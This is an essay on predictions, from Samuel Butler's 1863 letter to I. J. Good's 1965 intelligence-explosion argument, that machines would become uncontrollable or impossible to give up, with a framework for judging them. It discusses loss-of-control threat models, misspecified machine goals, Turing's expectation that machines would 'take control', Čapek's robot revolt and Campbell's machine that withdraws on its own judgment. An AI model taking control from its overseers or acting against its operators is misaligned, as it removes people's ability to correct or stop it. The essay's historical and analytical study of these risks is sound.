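# Predictions that computers would become uncontrollable or impossible to give up, and how they turned out

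## What these predictions claim and how to judge them

Since the 1860s, writers have predicted that people would lose control of the machines they built, or that societies would become too dependent on machines to give them up. The English novelist Samuel Butler raised both possibilities decades before anyone built an electronic computer. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, three founding figures of computing, later raised the worry about computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks for policymakers, traces today's concern about AI back to these three. Most people who made these predictions were afraid, but some internet enthusiasts in the 1990s looked forward to a network that no government could rule.

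Whether these predictions were right depends on what they meant. "Uncontrollable" covers several different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. "Impossible to give up" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to computers in general or to a single system in one office.

### Uncontrollable in what sense?

The easiest case to imagine is a machine that does something its operators don't want and that they can't stop or correct. AI researchers call this active loss of control, and it can happen even if the machine has no malice or mind. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

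A technology can also be unsteered, meaning that nobody decides how far it spreads or what it does to society, even if every machine obeys its operator perfectly. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) collected many statements of this view, including one by the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Heisenberg thought that technical civilisation had "gone far beyond any control through human forces", because nations that adopted science and industry grew strong and the others had to follow. What the AI literature calls passive loss of control is also a case of this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it as people handing important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or because their competitors are doing the same.

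The economist Seymour Melman made a good objection to the idea that nobody steers technology, and Winner reports it fairly. Writing about the American arms industry, Melman disliked theories in which weapons hold people captive. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote, and he thought it more useful to find out who was making the decisions. So before accepting that nobody steers a technology, one has to check whether someone is steering it without admitting it.

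Finally, a technology may be ungovernable, meaning that no state can regulate its use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists some reasons why this might happen with AI. Major laws take years to draft and pass while the best systems improve from month to month, a system from one country operates in many others, and firms can move to wherever the rules are loosest. These reasons show that regulation is difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible. A technology that states can't regulate may still be firmly under the control of the company that makes it.

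Some famous warnings fit none of these descriptions. Wiener wrote in 1950 that one group of people might use machines "helpless by themselves" to increase its control over everyone else (quoted in Müller 2022, *The History of Digital Ethics*). The operators lose no control, but the people affected can no longer stop or correct what happens to them, so judging such predictions requires asking who loses control, and to whom. Winner also records a more modest complaint, that people do not understand the technology around them. That is surely true, but people can control technology without understanding it, as most drivers do when they brake a car whose engine they could not repair.

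In the broadest useful sense, loss of control means that the people responsible for a machine or technology can no longer stop, correct or steer it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed other definitions and found no consensus. In car safety the phrase can mean a skid that takes the vehicle off the driver's path. A bill before the US Senate covers an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which on a plain reading includes ordinary bugs. The playbook's own strictest category includes only permanent events of the greatest severity, such as human extinction. The same event could therefore make a forecaster right under the Senate bill's definition and wrong under the playbook's strictest one.

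### Degrees of irreversibility

The definitions differ on whether people can regain control. An earlier edition of the international safety report referred to "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition describes regaining control as "extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification of incidents on the distinction between costly and impossible. For computers in general, nearly everything of interest is in the "costly" category, since hardly anything about them is strictly impossible to undo. Irreversibility is better understood as a matter of degree, measured by how far the burden of removing a technology exceeds what anyone able to remove it will accept.

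In an invented example, a manufacturer with 3,000 employees replaces its payroll clerks with a computer. After a year the computer still misprints cheques, and the director considers going back to the old system. This is a real option because the old ledgers are in the basement and the clerks, who have moved to other departments, remember the work. The change would cost £50,000, and she would pay £80,000 to be rid of the computer.

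Twenty years later, after another bad month, she considers going back to paper again. The clerks have retired. The tax office accepts only electronic returns, the bank requires a payment file, and the pension fund and the time clocks at the gate are connected to the same system. Because the computer could handle them, managers and unions have also agreed on hundreds of bonuses and shift rates that no roomful of clerks could work out by Friday. Going back would now cost £4 million, ten times the £400,000 she would pay at most. Even now, going back is not impossible. She might offer £1 million if the system left everyone without wages for three months, and the calculation would change completely if a government ordered all employers back to paper.

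More things came to rely on the machine over those twenty years, even if the machine itself did not change. In this process, called embedding, other systems, skills and institutions come to depend on a technology, and each of them makes it harder to remove.

The £4 million is the price of doing without computers altogether. Suppose that moving to a different software company costs £300,000. That is less than the director is willing to pay, so she can do it this year. The format of the bank's payment file is another matter. She cannot change it at any price, because every bank and employer would have to change with her, though the banks acting together could. So "we are stuck with it" is false of her supplier and true in practice of computers. Of the file format, which is a standard, it is true of her alone and false of the banks as a group. (Economists study such cases under the name of lock-in.)

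People often confuse these levels. A firm that changes its software every five years may still be unable to manage without software. The survival of a clumsy old standard does not prove that society could not live without computers. The same caution applies to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to all of them. This is dependence on particular suppliers, which does not by itself show whether hospitals or banks could do without AI.

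The payroll machine followed its instructions throughout, and the director could switch it off at any moment, but she had no affordable way to carry on without it. A technology can therefore be close to irreversible while still working exactly as instructed. The two ideas do overlap, though, because an operator who cannot afford to stop a machine has lost some control over it, even if the off switch works.

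### Hope and fear with the same facts

Heisenberg added that technical civilisation was beyond control "whether one calls it progress or danger". A surprising number of optimists and pessimists agree on the factual claim and differ only in how they feel about it.

In *Reading "All About" Computerization*, the computer scientist and sociologist Rob Kling (1994) sorted non-fiction about computers into genres, two of which he called technological utopianism and technological anti-utopianism. His examples include two writers who expected people to rely on searchable machine archives but disagreed about how this would affect them. In the 1940s the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a desk-sized machine, the memex, with which a lawyer or historian could search vast archives, and he hoped it would lift the human spirit. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum looked at the data bank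 of news that the *New York Times* was building and concluded that computers were becoming an instrument for destroying history, because people would stop counting anything outside the system as fact.

Kling found that utopian and anti-utopian writing share most of their habits. Writers in both genres look to the future, treat everyone's experience as much the same, and make technology the force that dominates social life. He then named four weaknesses. Utopians leave out conflict, while anti-utopians describe conflicts that one side has already won. Neither says much about how unevenly technical skill is spread, with most people competent at some tasks and muddling through others. Utopians expect more technology to solve the problems that technology causes, and anti-utopians tend to undervalue what it does well. Kling considered the fourth weakness fatal, which is that both present the changes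 they foresee as virtually certain to follow once the technology is in use. Weizenbaum, for example, wrote without qualification that "soon a supersystem will be built". Kling replied that trained historians check original sources and might well use a news archive without depending on it entirely.

Belonging to one of these genres is not enough reason to dismiss a prediction. Kling was studying how people write, and a badly argued prediction can still come true. He also conceded that the careful observers he preferred usually focused too much on the present to examine long-term possibilities well.

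The debate about AI has the same structure. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) point out that whether AI will transform society is a separate question from whether the transformation will be good, and has to be answered first. They group those who fear extinction with those who promise abundance as "transformationalists", and contrast them with sceptics who doubt that the transformation will happen. Agreement between an enthusiast and an alarmist is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because both may have started from the same assumption. The factual part of a prediction should also be scored separately. Two people who predicted in 1995 that no state could regulate the internet should get the same score, even if one hoped for that outcome and the other dreaded it.

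### Five verdicts

The factual part of a prediction can end up in one of five ways:

- It *held* if what the author foretold happened, in the author's sense of the words and by the author's date, if there was one.
- It *held in part* if some of it happened, or if it happened later, in fewer places or to a lesser degree.
- It *failed* if the date passed without the event, or if something happened that the prediction ruled out.
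- It was *averted* if it did not come true because people acted on the warning.
- It is *undecided* if it could still go either way, or if the evidence does not settle the matter.

Some part of nearly every prediction came true, so a verdict of "held in part" means little unless one says which part held and whether that part mattered to the author's argument.

Dates cause the most trouble in judging these predictions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted, in a sentence that Müller quotes, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 1985 they were not, so the prediction failed. Without the deadline, it would still be undecided today. A prediction that something will happen some day remains undecided until it happens, however many years go by, though one can check any intermediate steps the author named. A claim that people will *never* be able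 to give computers up would be refuted by one society that gave them up and carried on, but no number of years can confirm it.

Warnings raise a different problem, because a warning can prevent what it predicts. Suppose a consultant had told the payroll director in the first year that she would soon be unable to go back to paper, and she had therefore kept four clerks and had them run one month's pay by hand every year. Twenty years later she could still go back, and an outsider would think the consultant had been wrong. But someone whose warning was simply mistaken can also claim that the problem was averted. That verdict should therefore require a record that people acted because of the warning, a reason to think their action removed the cause, and ideally a comparable firm that did nothing and got stuck.

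Predictions can also help bring about what they predict. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in an inevitable transformation by AI creates pressure to get there first, which makes the transformation more likely. Kling worried that anti-utopian writing might produce despair and inaction, and Melman called the idea of runaway weapons self-defeating for much the same reason. A prediction that came true partly because people believed it still came true, but it is weaker evidence that the outcome was unavoidable.

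Memory is the remaining difficulty in judging these predictions. Madey and Gilovich (1993), in *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information*, report four experiments in which people whose expectations had no particular time attached remembered what confirmed them better than what did not. Undated predictions, which already have no deadline to miss, therefore also benefit from selective memory. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of research on the feeling of having "known it all along", explain that people who know an outcome selectively recall information that fits it. Committing to a prediction beforehand is a partial remedy. In *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information*, people who did this remembered the strongest surprises as well as the strongest confirmations, while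 those who gave their expectation only afterwards remembered outcomes less well the more surprising they were.

These experiments tested individual memory, so applying them to the reputations of books over a century and a half is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable, because editors and essayists reprint the passages that turned out right, and few people look for the forgotten books that got it wrong. The best protection is to start with what people predicted and then look for the outcomes, including the misses, rather than searching backwards from the present for someone who saw it coming.

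Even a strikingly accurate prediction may be partly luck. Winner recounts that Edgar Allan Poe saw a famous chess-playing automaton in 1835 and correctly concluded that a man was hidden inside. Poe's decisive argument was that the automaton sometimes lost, but he was wrong to assume that a pure machine would always win.

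## Machines as rulers and as life support in writing before the computer, 1863 to 1935

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old English sheep farmer who had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He asked what machines would become if they too were evolving, and concluded that people were building their own successors. He gave no date beyond "the course of ages".

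### Butler's argument of 1863

Butler began *Darwin Among the Machines* with how quickly machines had developed, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. Animals and plants, he wrote, had advanced slowly by comparison.

Machines do not breed as animals do, so Butler proposed that usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. Owners keep and improve the designs that serve them and abandon the rest. He thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction this way. Engineers were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expected to become for machines what intellect had been for humans.

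Even then, the machines would need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. Butler inferred that they would treat people kindly, as farmers treat useful animals, and that people would probably be better off than before. People would bring the machines to power without any plotting on the machines' part, because it was in people's own interest to improve them. More people were spending their days minding machines, and more were spending their lives developing them. Butler therefore considered the machines' supremacy "simply a question of time".

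The economic part of Butler's argument is sound and doesn't depend on the comparison to animals. The argument is weaker where he asserted that self-regulation would grow into something like a mind, because he did not explain how. A governor keeps a steam engine's speed steady by itself, but it has no purposes, and it is hard to see how something without purposes could rule anybody.

Butler ended by calling for war against the machines. He wrote that everyone who wished humanity well should destroy every machine, without exception. To anyone who objected that this was impossible, he replied that the objection "proves that the mischief is already done" and that people have accepted their slavery.

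People can be unable to give something up without being ruled by it, so a reader's refusal to destroy the machines does not prove that they are in charge. Butler himself gave a counterexample when he wrote that if every animal in Great Britain except humans died, and foreign trade stopped at the same time, the loss of human life would be fearful. Victorian Britain could not give up its livestock either, but the livestock did not rule it. Butler's demand also covers spades, and a country could give up many of its steam engines long before it could give up digging.

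Part of Butler's argument holds up. He saw that a long series of sensible purchases could leave people too dependent on machines to stop them, like the director with her payroll computer.

### Limbs, parasites and jokes

Two years later Butler contradicted himself in the same newspaper. In "Lucubratio Ebria", later collected in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he called it a mistake to treat machines as living things that would triumph over mankind. He attributed the idea to "a previous correspondent", meaning himself.

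Butler now argued that machines were extra limbs. The first ape to carry a stick had added to its body, and the Victorian gentleman was still doing so with his umbrella, his watch and the pocket-book that served as his memory. A railway train was a foot that five hundred people could own at once. On this view, giving up machines would be a kind of amputation. Butler also doubted that any people had lived without tools for "millions and millions of years". This conflicts with the 1863 letter, which ended by treating the inability to give up machines as proof that human servitude had begun, because by that test it began with the stick.

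Some people had many more of these limbs than others. Butler joked that someone who can afford steamship passage is a more highly organised being than someone who cannot, and that the Rothschilds, the banking family, were the most astonishing organisms the world had seen. Here Butler moves from what machines do to people to who owns them, which is close to Melman's later question about the arms industry.

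Butler returned to the danger in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a survey of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, people and machines still developed together in the novel, but the machines had become parasites that "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". Machines might also make strong and weak people equally able to survive, so that the human body would waste away over the generations.

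In the novel, Butler gave a better answer to the objection that machines do not reproduce. Hardly any machine copies itself, but groups of machines regularly make other machines. He compared this with flowers that need bees to pollinate them and with ant colonies, where only some ants breed.

The inhabitants of Butler's imaginary country act on the warning. As Rekveld recounts in *darwin among the machines*, they destroy all machines invented after a certain date to keep machines from becoming conscious. This is a less drastic version of what the objector Butler imagined in 1863 had called impossible, because they keep their older tools.

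Samuel Butler called the theory "obviously absurd" in a letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". In the novel he had wanted to show how easily ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd claim plausible. His hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity.

This disclaimer is not entirely convincing. Butler revered Darwin, and he was writing to clear himself after critics accused him of laughing at Darwin's theory. He had also written four versions of the idea in nine years, which suggests he was at least partly serious. Rekveld reports that the historian Lewis Mumford took everything in the 1863 letter seriously except the call to destroy all machines. In *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their 2020 book on the same history, Taylor and Dorin quote the novelist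 E. M. Forster, who admired Butler's habit of "muddling up the actual and the impossible".

Butler stood by the article about limbs more firmly. It opens with a glass of hot whisky, but he told a correspondent that he had written it "upon tea, not upon whiskey" and had weighed nearly every sentence, according to Darwin Online's *The Germs of Erewhon and of Life and Habit*. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, reproduced by the text archive NZETC, he wrote that the article's view of machines had led him to a theory he still thought "quite sound". He probably never expected machines to rule but did believe that tools remake the people who use them.

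George Eliot made the argument without giving machines minds. In her essay "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879), the narrator imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put unskilled workers out of a job first and the cleverest people last, while human bodies turn "pale, pulpy, and cretinous". Eventually humans die out and the unconscious machines carry on. Butler thought she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*, but Taylor and Dorin argue in *Babbage Meets Darwin* that she knew Darwin and the science of the day well enough to have developed the idea independently.

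### Forster's failing Machine

Forster (1909) kept the theme of human dependence on machines but left out the machines' rebellion. In *The Machine Stops*, humanity lives underground in identical rooms, where people press buttons for food, music, medicine and conversation, all supplied by one worldwide Machine.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people become more dependent on the Machine through small decisions that each look reasonable. Beds are the same size everywhere because adding a second size would require vast alterations to the Machine. Airships fly empty because it is easier to keep the service running than to stop it. The authorities abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface, since no advanced thinker wants to go there, and hardly anyone objects.

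Knowledge of the Machine disappears in much the same way. Those who serve it know their own duties better each year and their neighbours' duties less, until no one understands "the monster as a whole". The people who once did have died, leaving instructions. The Mending Apparatus, which is itself part of the Machine, does the repairs.

The first sign of trouble is a gasping noise in the symphonies that Vashti, a lecturer, listens to. She complains, and a committee promises to fix the problem shortly but never does. After a while she hears the gasps as part of the melody. Other people get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. They protest in earnest only when their beds fail to appear, and the committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Officials ask the people of Sumatra to study the central power station in France. Then communications fail all over the world,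 the light and air fail, and the people in the tunnels die.

Vashti's son Kuno sometimes sounds like Butler in 1863, as when he complains that the Machine no longer does what people want and would let them die if it could run without them. But the plot doesn't require the Machine to have a will, because it kills people by stopping. That makes Forster's fear better founded than Butler's, since every step has an ordinary cause: experts die, users tolerate faults, and the repair system depends on the Machine it is supposed to repair.

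Forster did make the collapse easier to bring about by giving his world a single Machine with no rival and no manual fallback, and apparently no one whose job is to understand all of it. He also left survivors, people Kuno has met on the surface who do not share the city's fatal dependence on the Machine.

### Revolt, and a machine that leaves

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" into English, is about a robot revolt. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, retells the plot. A factory makes artificial workers, called robots, from living material and uses them for most of its own work. A scientist experiments with giving them feelings such as pain and irritability. The robots come to despise their masters and rise against them, until the only humans left alive are those besieged in the factory. All these people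 have to bargain with is the written formula, which the robots need to make more robots. Among the writers in the survey, only Čapek gave much thought to whether people could control how machines reproduce.

The American writer John W. Campbell imagined a gentler ending in "The Machine" (1935). A human-like race on another planet tells a thinking machine to build better versions of itself. The resulting machine looks after these people so well that they lose their intelligence and their ability to fend for themselves, and start to treat it as a god. It decides that its presence is harming them and leaves so that they can learn to live independently again. Campbell therefore assumed that people can regain lost skills once the support is gone, but in his story a wise and well-meaning machine has to decide to withdraw it because the people no longer can.

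### What came of it

Taylor and Dorin sort these visions into three groups by outcome. In the first, machines replace people as the dominant intelligence, and most of the writers thought the rise of such machines was inevitable. The second group concerns human evolution, and includes both the bodies that waste away in *Erewhon* and the bodies extended by machines in "Lucubratio Ebria". The third concerns society, where people serve machines, live in leisure, or separate from machines altogether.

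This classification works for a survey of self-reproducing machines, but it has no heading for breakdown. Forster's story appears under self-repair, feeble bodies and scholarly leisure, none of which covers the collapse that gives the story its title. Taylor and Dorin also warn of a possible bias towards gloom, since most of the writers they cover were young white men, and their own search was mainly for works in English. To judge the predictions, it is more useful to consider each claim separately.

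The prediction of growing dependence *held*. The world's population has grown from roughly 1.3 billion in 1863 to more than 8 billion now, and farmers could not feed that many people without engines, pumps and factory-made fertiliser. Butler's forecast that ever more people would spend their days minding machines is harder to judge, because automation has both created and removed many such jobs.

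The prediction that people would lose skills *held in part*. Most people today could not grow their own food or repair the devices they use, and probably no one understands every component of a national power grid. But Forster's plot depends on people losing the ability to repair the machine, and that has not happened. Societies still train people to repair the pieces, and engineers have so far been able to restore service after large computer outages. The prediction that the human body would waste away is *undecided*, since evolution of that kind would take many generations. People in rich countries are taller and live longer than in 1863, but the likely reasons are food and medicine, so these gains are little evidence about inherited change.

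Machines that help to make machines were already common when Butler wrote. Whether machines will ever reproduce without people is *undecided*. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* dates the first simple mechanical replication to the 1950s and the first self-replicating software to the 1960s, and mentions Lego-based replicators that have worked in the laboratory. These all fall well short of a machine that could gather raw materials and build its own offspring. Taylor and Dorin wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet built a large mechanical one. They also knew of no serious scientific work on machines that design their successors, but that is now out of date, because AI companies use their models to write much of the code for new ones.

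Machines have not come to rule people, but Butler and Eliot gave no deadline, so their forecast is *undecided* rather than failed. Butler's claim that servitude had already begun in his own time was wrong, because he had shown only that people needed their machines. Alan Turing cited Butler's idea in 1951, when electronic computers existed.

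## Turing, Wiener and Good on losing control of computers, 1946 to 1965

In November 1946 the Christchurch newspaper that had printed Samuel Butler's letter about machines carried a report from London, *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946). Lord Mountbatten, an admiral who specialised in radio, had told a dinner of radio engineers about a machine that could work out the path of a missile in four seconds, a task that took a mathematician ten days. Mountbatten said engineers were now designing machines capable of "choice and judgment", and that one of them might even play chess. He also expected a library the size of a desk, much like Bush's memex, and he told scientists to stop denying responsibility for the consequences of their inventions.

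Other early reports were cheerful or matter-of-fact. The Daily Mail's *Electric brain thinks for man* (1946) mentioned the brain alongside new cookers that would make dinner in minutes. *Machine with a Memory* (1947) gave the price of Britain's planned Automatic Computing Engine (ACE) as £125,000 and likened it to a giant radio set. The scientists it listed included Alan Turing, the physicist Douglas Hartree and Sir Charles Darwin, the naturalist's grandson. The National Physical Laboratory, which sponsored the ACE, generated some of this interest through press releases that presented the machine as a major national project, according to The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Alan Turing's Electronic Brain*.

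Newspapers were alarmed too. Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* collects examples from the late 1940s and early 1950s, which warned that "the controlled monster" was about to become "the monster in control" and that people would sink to "degenerate serfs". When engineers showed a pilot version of the ACE to the public, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". Some scientists were also uneasy. In 1948 William Grey Walter, a pioneer of cybernetics, saw "something sinister" in the new machines, according to Proudfoot's *Mocking AI Panic* (2015). None of these quotations includes an explanation of how a machine for calculating trajectories would come to rule people.

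Hartree disliked the term "electronic brain", and within a week of Mountbatten's speech he wrote to *The Times* that computers "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators (quoted in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, 2024). In 1949 he also cited Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything. According to Gonçalves in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Hartree also associated talk of thinking machines with a fashion for decrying "human reason", a path that he said "leads straight to Nazism".

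If Hartree was right, nobody needed to fear computers, because they would only ever do what their operators instructed. Turing replied in 1950 that computers do take people by surprise, as the BBC's *A Point of View* explains. But his main answer was that a machine could learn.

### Turing's pupil

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it. A schoolmaster who knew nothing about its inner workings would teach it through a typewriter keyboard, and it would spend much of its time playing chess and Go. The machine would record every statement and move. When it faced a choice, it would look up which choices had turned out well in similar situations. The schoolmaster would show it which outcomes were good or bad by using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain.

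Turing described several ways for people to steer the machine. The schoolmaster had his keys, and a mechanic could return the machine to an earlier state if he suspected a fault. Turing also wanted some of the machine's choices to depend on a tape of random 0s and 1s, which experimenters could replace with digits they had chosen. By forcing ten such choices, they could produce a development that would happen by chance in only about one machine in 1,024 (two to the tenth power).

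Turing then considered what would happen if such machines were possible. He expected intellectuals to fear for their jobs, probably wrongly, because trying to keep up with the machines would give them plenty to do. The machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", he thought, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect them "to take control" at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

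Turing's "therefore" skips a step, because a machine can be cleverer than its owner without being in charge, just as an employee can be cleverer than an employer. He seems to have assumed that the cleverest party ends up in control, which is roughly how humans came to dominate other animals. He didn't explain why the keys and the mechanic would no longer keep the machine under its owner's control.

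Turing considered the most obvious safeguard in another BBC talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", which Gonçalves (2023) quotes at length in *Irony with a Point*. People might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", Turing said, but even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He allowed that the switch might work, but the loss of rank still bothered him. He added that pigs or rats might also overtake humanity one day, but nobody worries about that because they have shown so little sign of getting cleverer. The danger from machines was "much closer", and if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

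Proudfoot thinks Turing was gently mocking the panic in the newspapers. He was certainly joking about the pigs, but he went on to call the machines the closer danger, which changes the purpose of the joke. The Oxford University Press post, which takes the same view as Proudfoot, stops quoting him just before that remark. Gonçalves argues that Turing was serious and that his target was intellectuals who guarded their own status. He finds the same argument in Turing's writing every year from 1947 to 1951, which is hard to reconcile with a passing joke. Even on this reading, Turing was hardly an alarmist, since he hoped that machines educated by individuals would help to distribute power.

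### Wiener and the checkers program

Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people concluded from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, so they dismissed Butler's warnings. Wiener's evidence against them was a checkers (draughts) program that learned, written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM.

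A simple program of this type scores every possible move by counting things such as pieces won and freedom to move, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. It then plays the move with the highest score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a captured piece adds 10 points and each lost square of mobility subtracts 3. A capture that loses two squares then scores 4, and the program plays it rather than a quiet move that scores 0. A learning program also reviews past games to find the weights that would have fitted the wins best. If it raises the penalty for a lost square to 6, the same capture scores minus 2, and the program plays the quiet move without anyone having told it to.

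Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training such programs could clearly beat the person who had written them, though they were still clumsy when few pieces were left on the board. He took this to show that they escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. They did escape complete control, but this is a rather small claim, because Samuel could still switch his program off or rewrite it even though he could no longer foresee its moves. The program could adjust its weights but could not go beyond the factors he had given it. Wiener said in a later interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (U.S. News & World Report, 1964), that the program beat its inventor only until the inventor "learned a little more about checkers".

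Wiener thought unforeseen behaviour was dangerous because machines might work so fast that people would understand what a machine had done only long after it had finished, when criticism was useless. He compared the operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who fall over because they can't feel where their limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory that a computer runs for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This is a better objection to relying on the power switch than any that Turing gave, because the owner can turn the computer off but doesn't know that he needs to.

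In the bottle example, the owner also gave the machine the wrong goal. He wanted profit but asked for output, which the machine delivered. Wiener found the same mistake in old tales about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt must first make sure that its goal is what people actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

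Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought armies would probably use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to define winning. If that definition differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival. In 1964 he added that nobody was an expert on atomic war, since an expert needs experience. He wanted systems that would show leaders what would happen if they launched the weapons and, above all, when not to.

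In this argument, a machine is dangerous when its goal is wrong and people find out too late. A fast machine leaves them less time to notice the mistake. Learning makes them notice later still, because operators are less able to predict what a machine will do when it changes its own strategy.

Wiener also made a weaker argument, based on slavery. He wrote that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their Roman masters. This argument supplies the step that Turing skipped, but only for machines that have their own aims, as slaves do. It also fits badly with the tales about magic, in which the magic causes trouble by obeying too literally.

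### Samuel's reply

Four months later, Samuel answered Wiener's paper in *Science*, the journal that had published it. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any "intentions" it seems to have are the programmer's, or are "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". He thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

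Samuel and Wiener were describing the same program, and much of their quarrel is about words. Samuel was talking about where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener was talking about what its makers know and when they know it. Suppose a programmer asks a computer for the ten-thousandth prime number. In Samuel's sense she has put the answer in, because it follows from her instructions, but it is new in Wiener's sense because she doesn't know it until the machine prints 104,729.

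Wiener's main argument didn't require a machine with a will either, and the bottle factory in his example has none. But Samuel's use of "intention" gives a strange result there. The owner intends a high output, and the pile of unsold bottles follows from that by the programmer's rules, so on Samuel's definition the pile is a subsidiary intention, although the owner wouldn't think of it as one. The word can be defined that way, but the owner could still go bankrupt.

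They also agreed that people would be to blame. When asked in 1964 about machines smarter than people, Wiener said that if people let themselves fall behind, it would be suicide, not assassination. He thought the danger came from "intellectual laziness", the habit of leaving everything to the machine.

The dispute rested on a factual disagreement about whether machines would often do serious harm in this way. Samuel returned to it two decades later, when the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on an early paper of Wiener's. Samuel (1981) praised the paper and thought Wiener's claim in it was still correct, that machines endangered people only as an embodiment of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". He wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that Wiener's fears had turned out "largely unjustified". In one draft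 he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

This was a reasonable description of events up to 1981 but a weak test of Wiener's warning, because few learning machines were doing anything important by then and the harm he described had had little chance to occur. Samuel did identify a plain error by Wiener, who had thought that much information work was beyond computers and had expected automatic factories sooner. By 1981 information processing was the main use of computers, and the automatic factory was still unfinished.

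### Irreversible knowledge

In the 1964 interview, a reporter asked Wiener whether it was too late to halt automation. "What has been done is irrevocable," he answered. He said the difficulty was more that computers were available than that people were using them. He called this "an irreversible piece of knowledge" and compared it to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate. Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the same magazine that trying to stop computer technology was like trying to keep a river from the sea, and that people could only build dams to control the flow.

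Wiener's claim is true, but it would be true of almost any invention. Engineers still know how to build hydrogen airships, but airlines don't fly them. If every employer went back to paper payroll tomorrow, somebody could still build a payroll computer, but that doesn't show how hard it would be to go back. Wiener partly conceded this in the same interview, saying that people had restrained advances before and that a country that makes a new weapon need not use it immediately. Samuel came closer to describing dependence on computers in 1981, when he mentioned in passing that the computer had become "a necessary tool in many fields".

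### Good's last invention

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was both more hopeful and more extreme. In an early version of his argument, Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. It would lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He set out the best-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In premises, it runs as follows:

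1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

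The early steps of Good's argument are close to true by definition, with one gap. Good compared his machine with any single person, but large teams design computers, and those teams need factories and experiments as well as ideas. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still design computers more slowly than the whole industry does.

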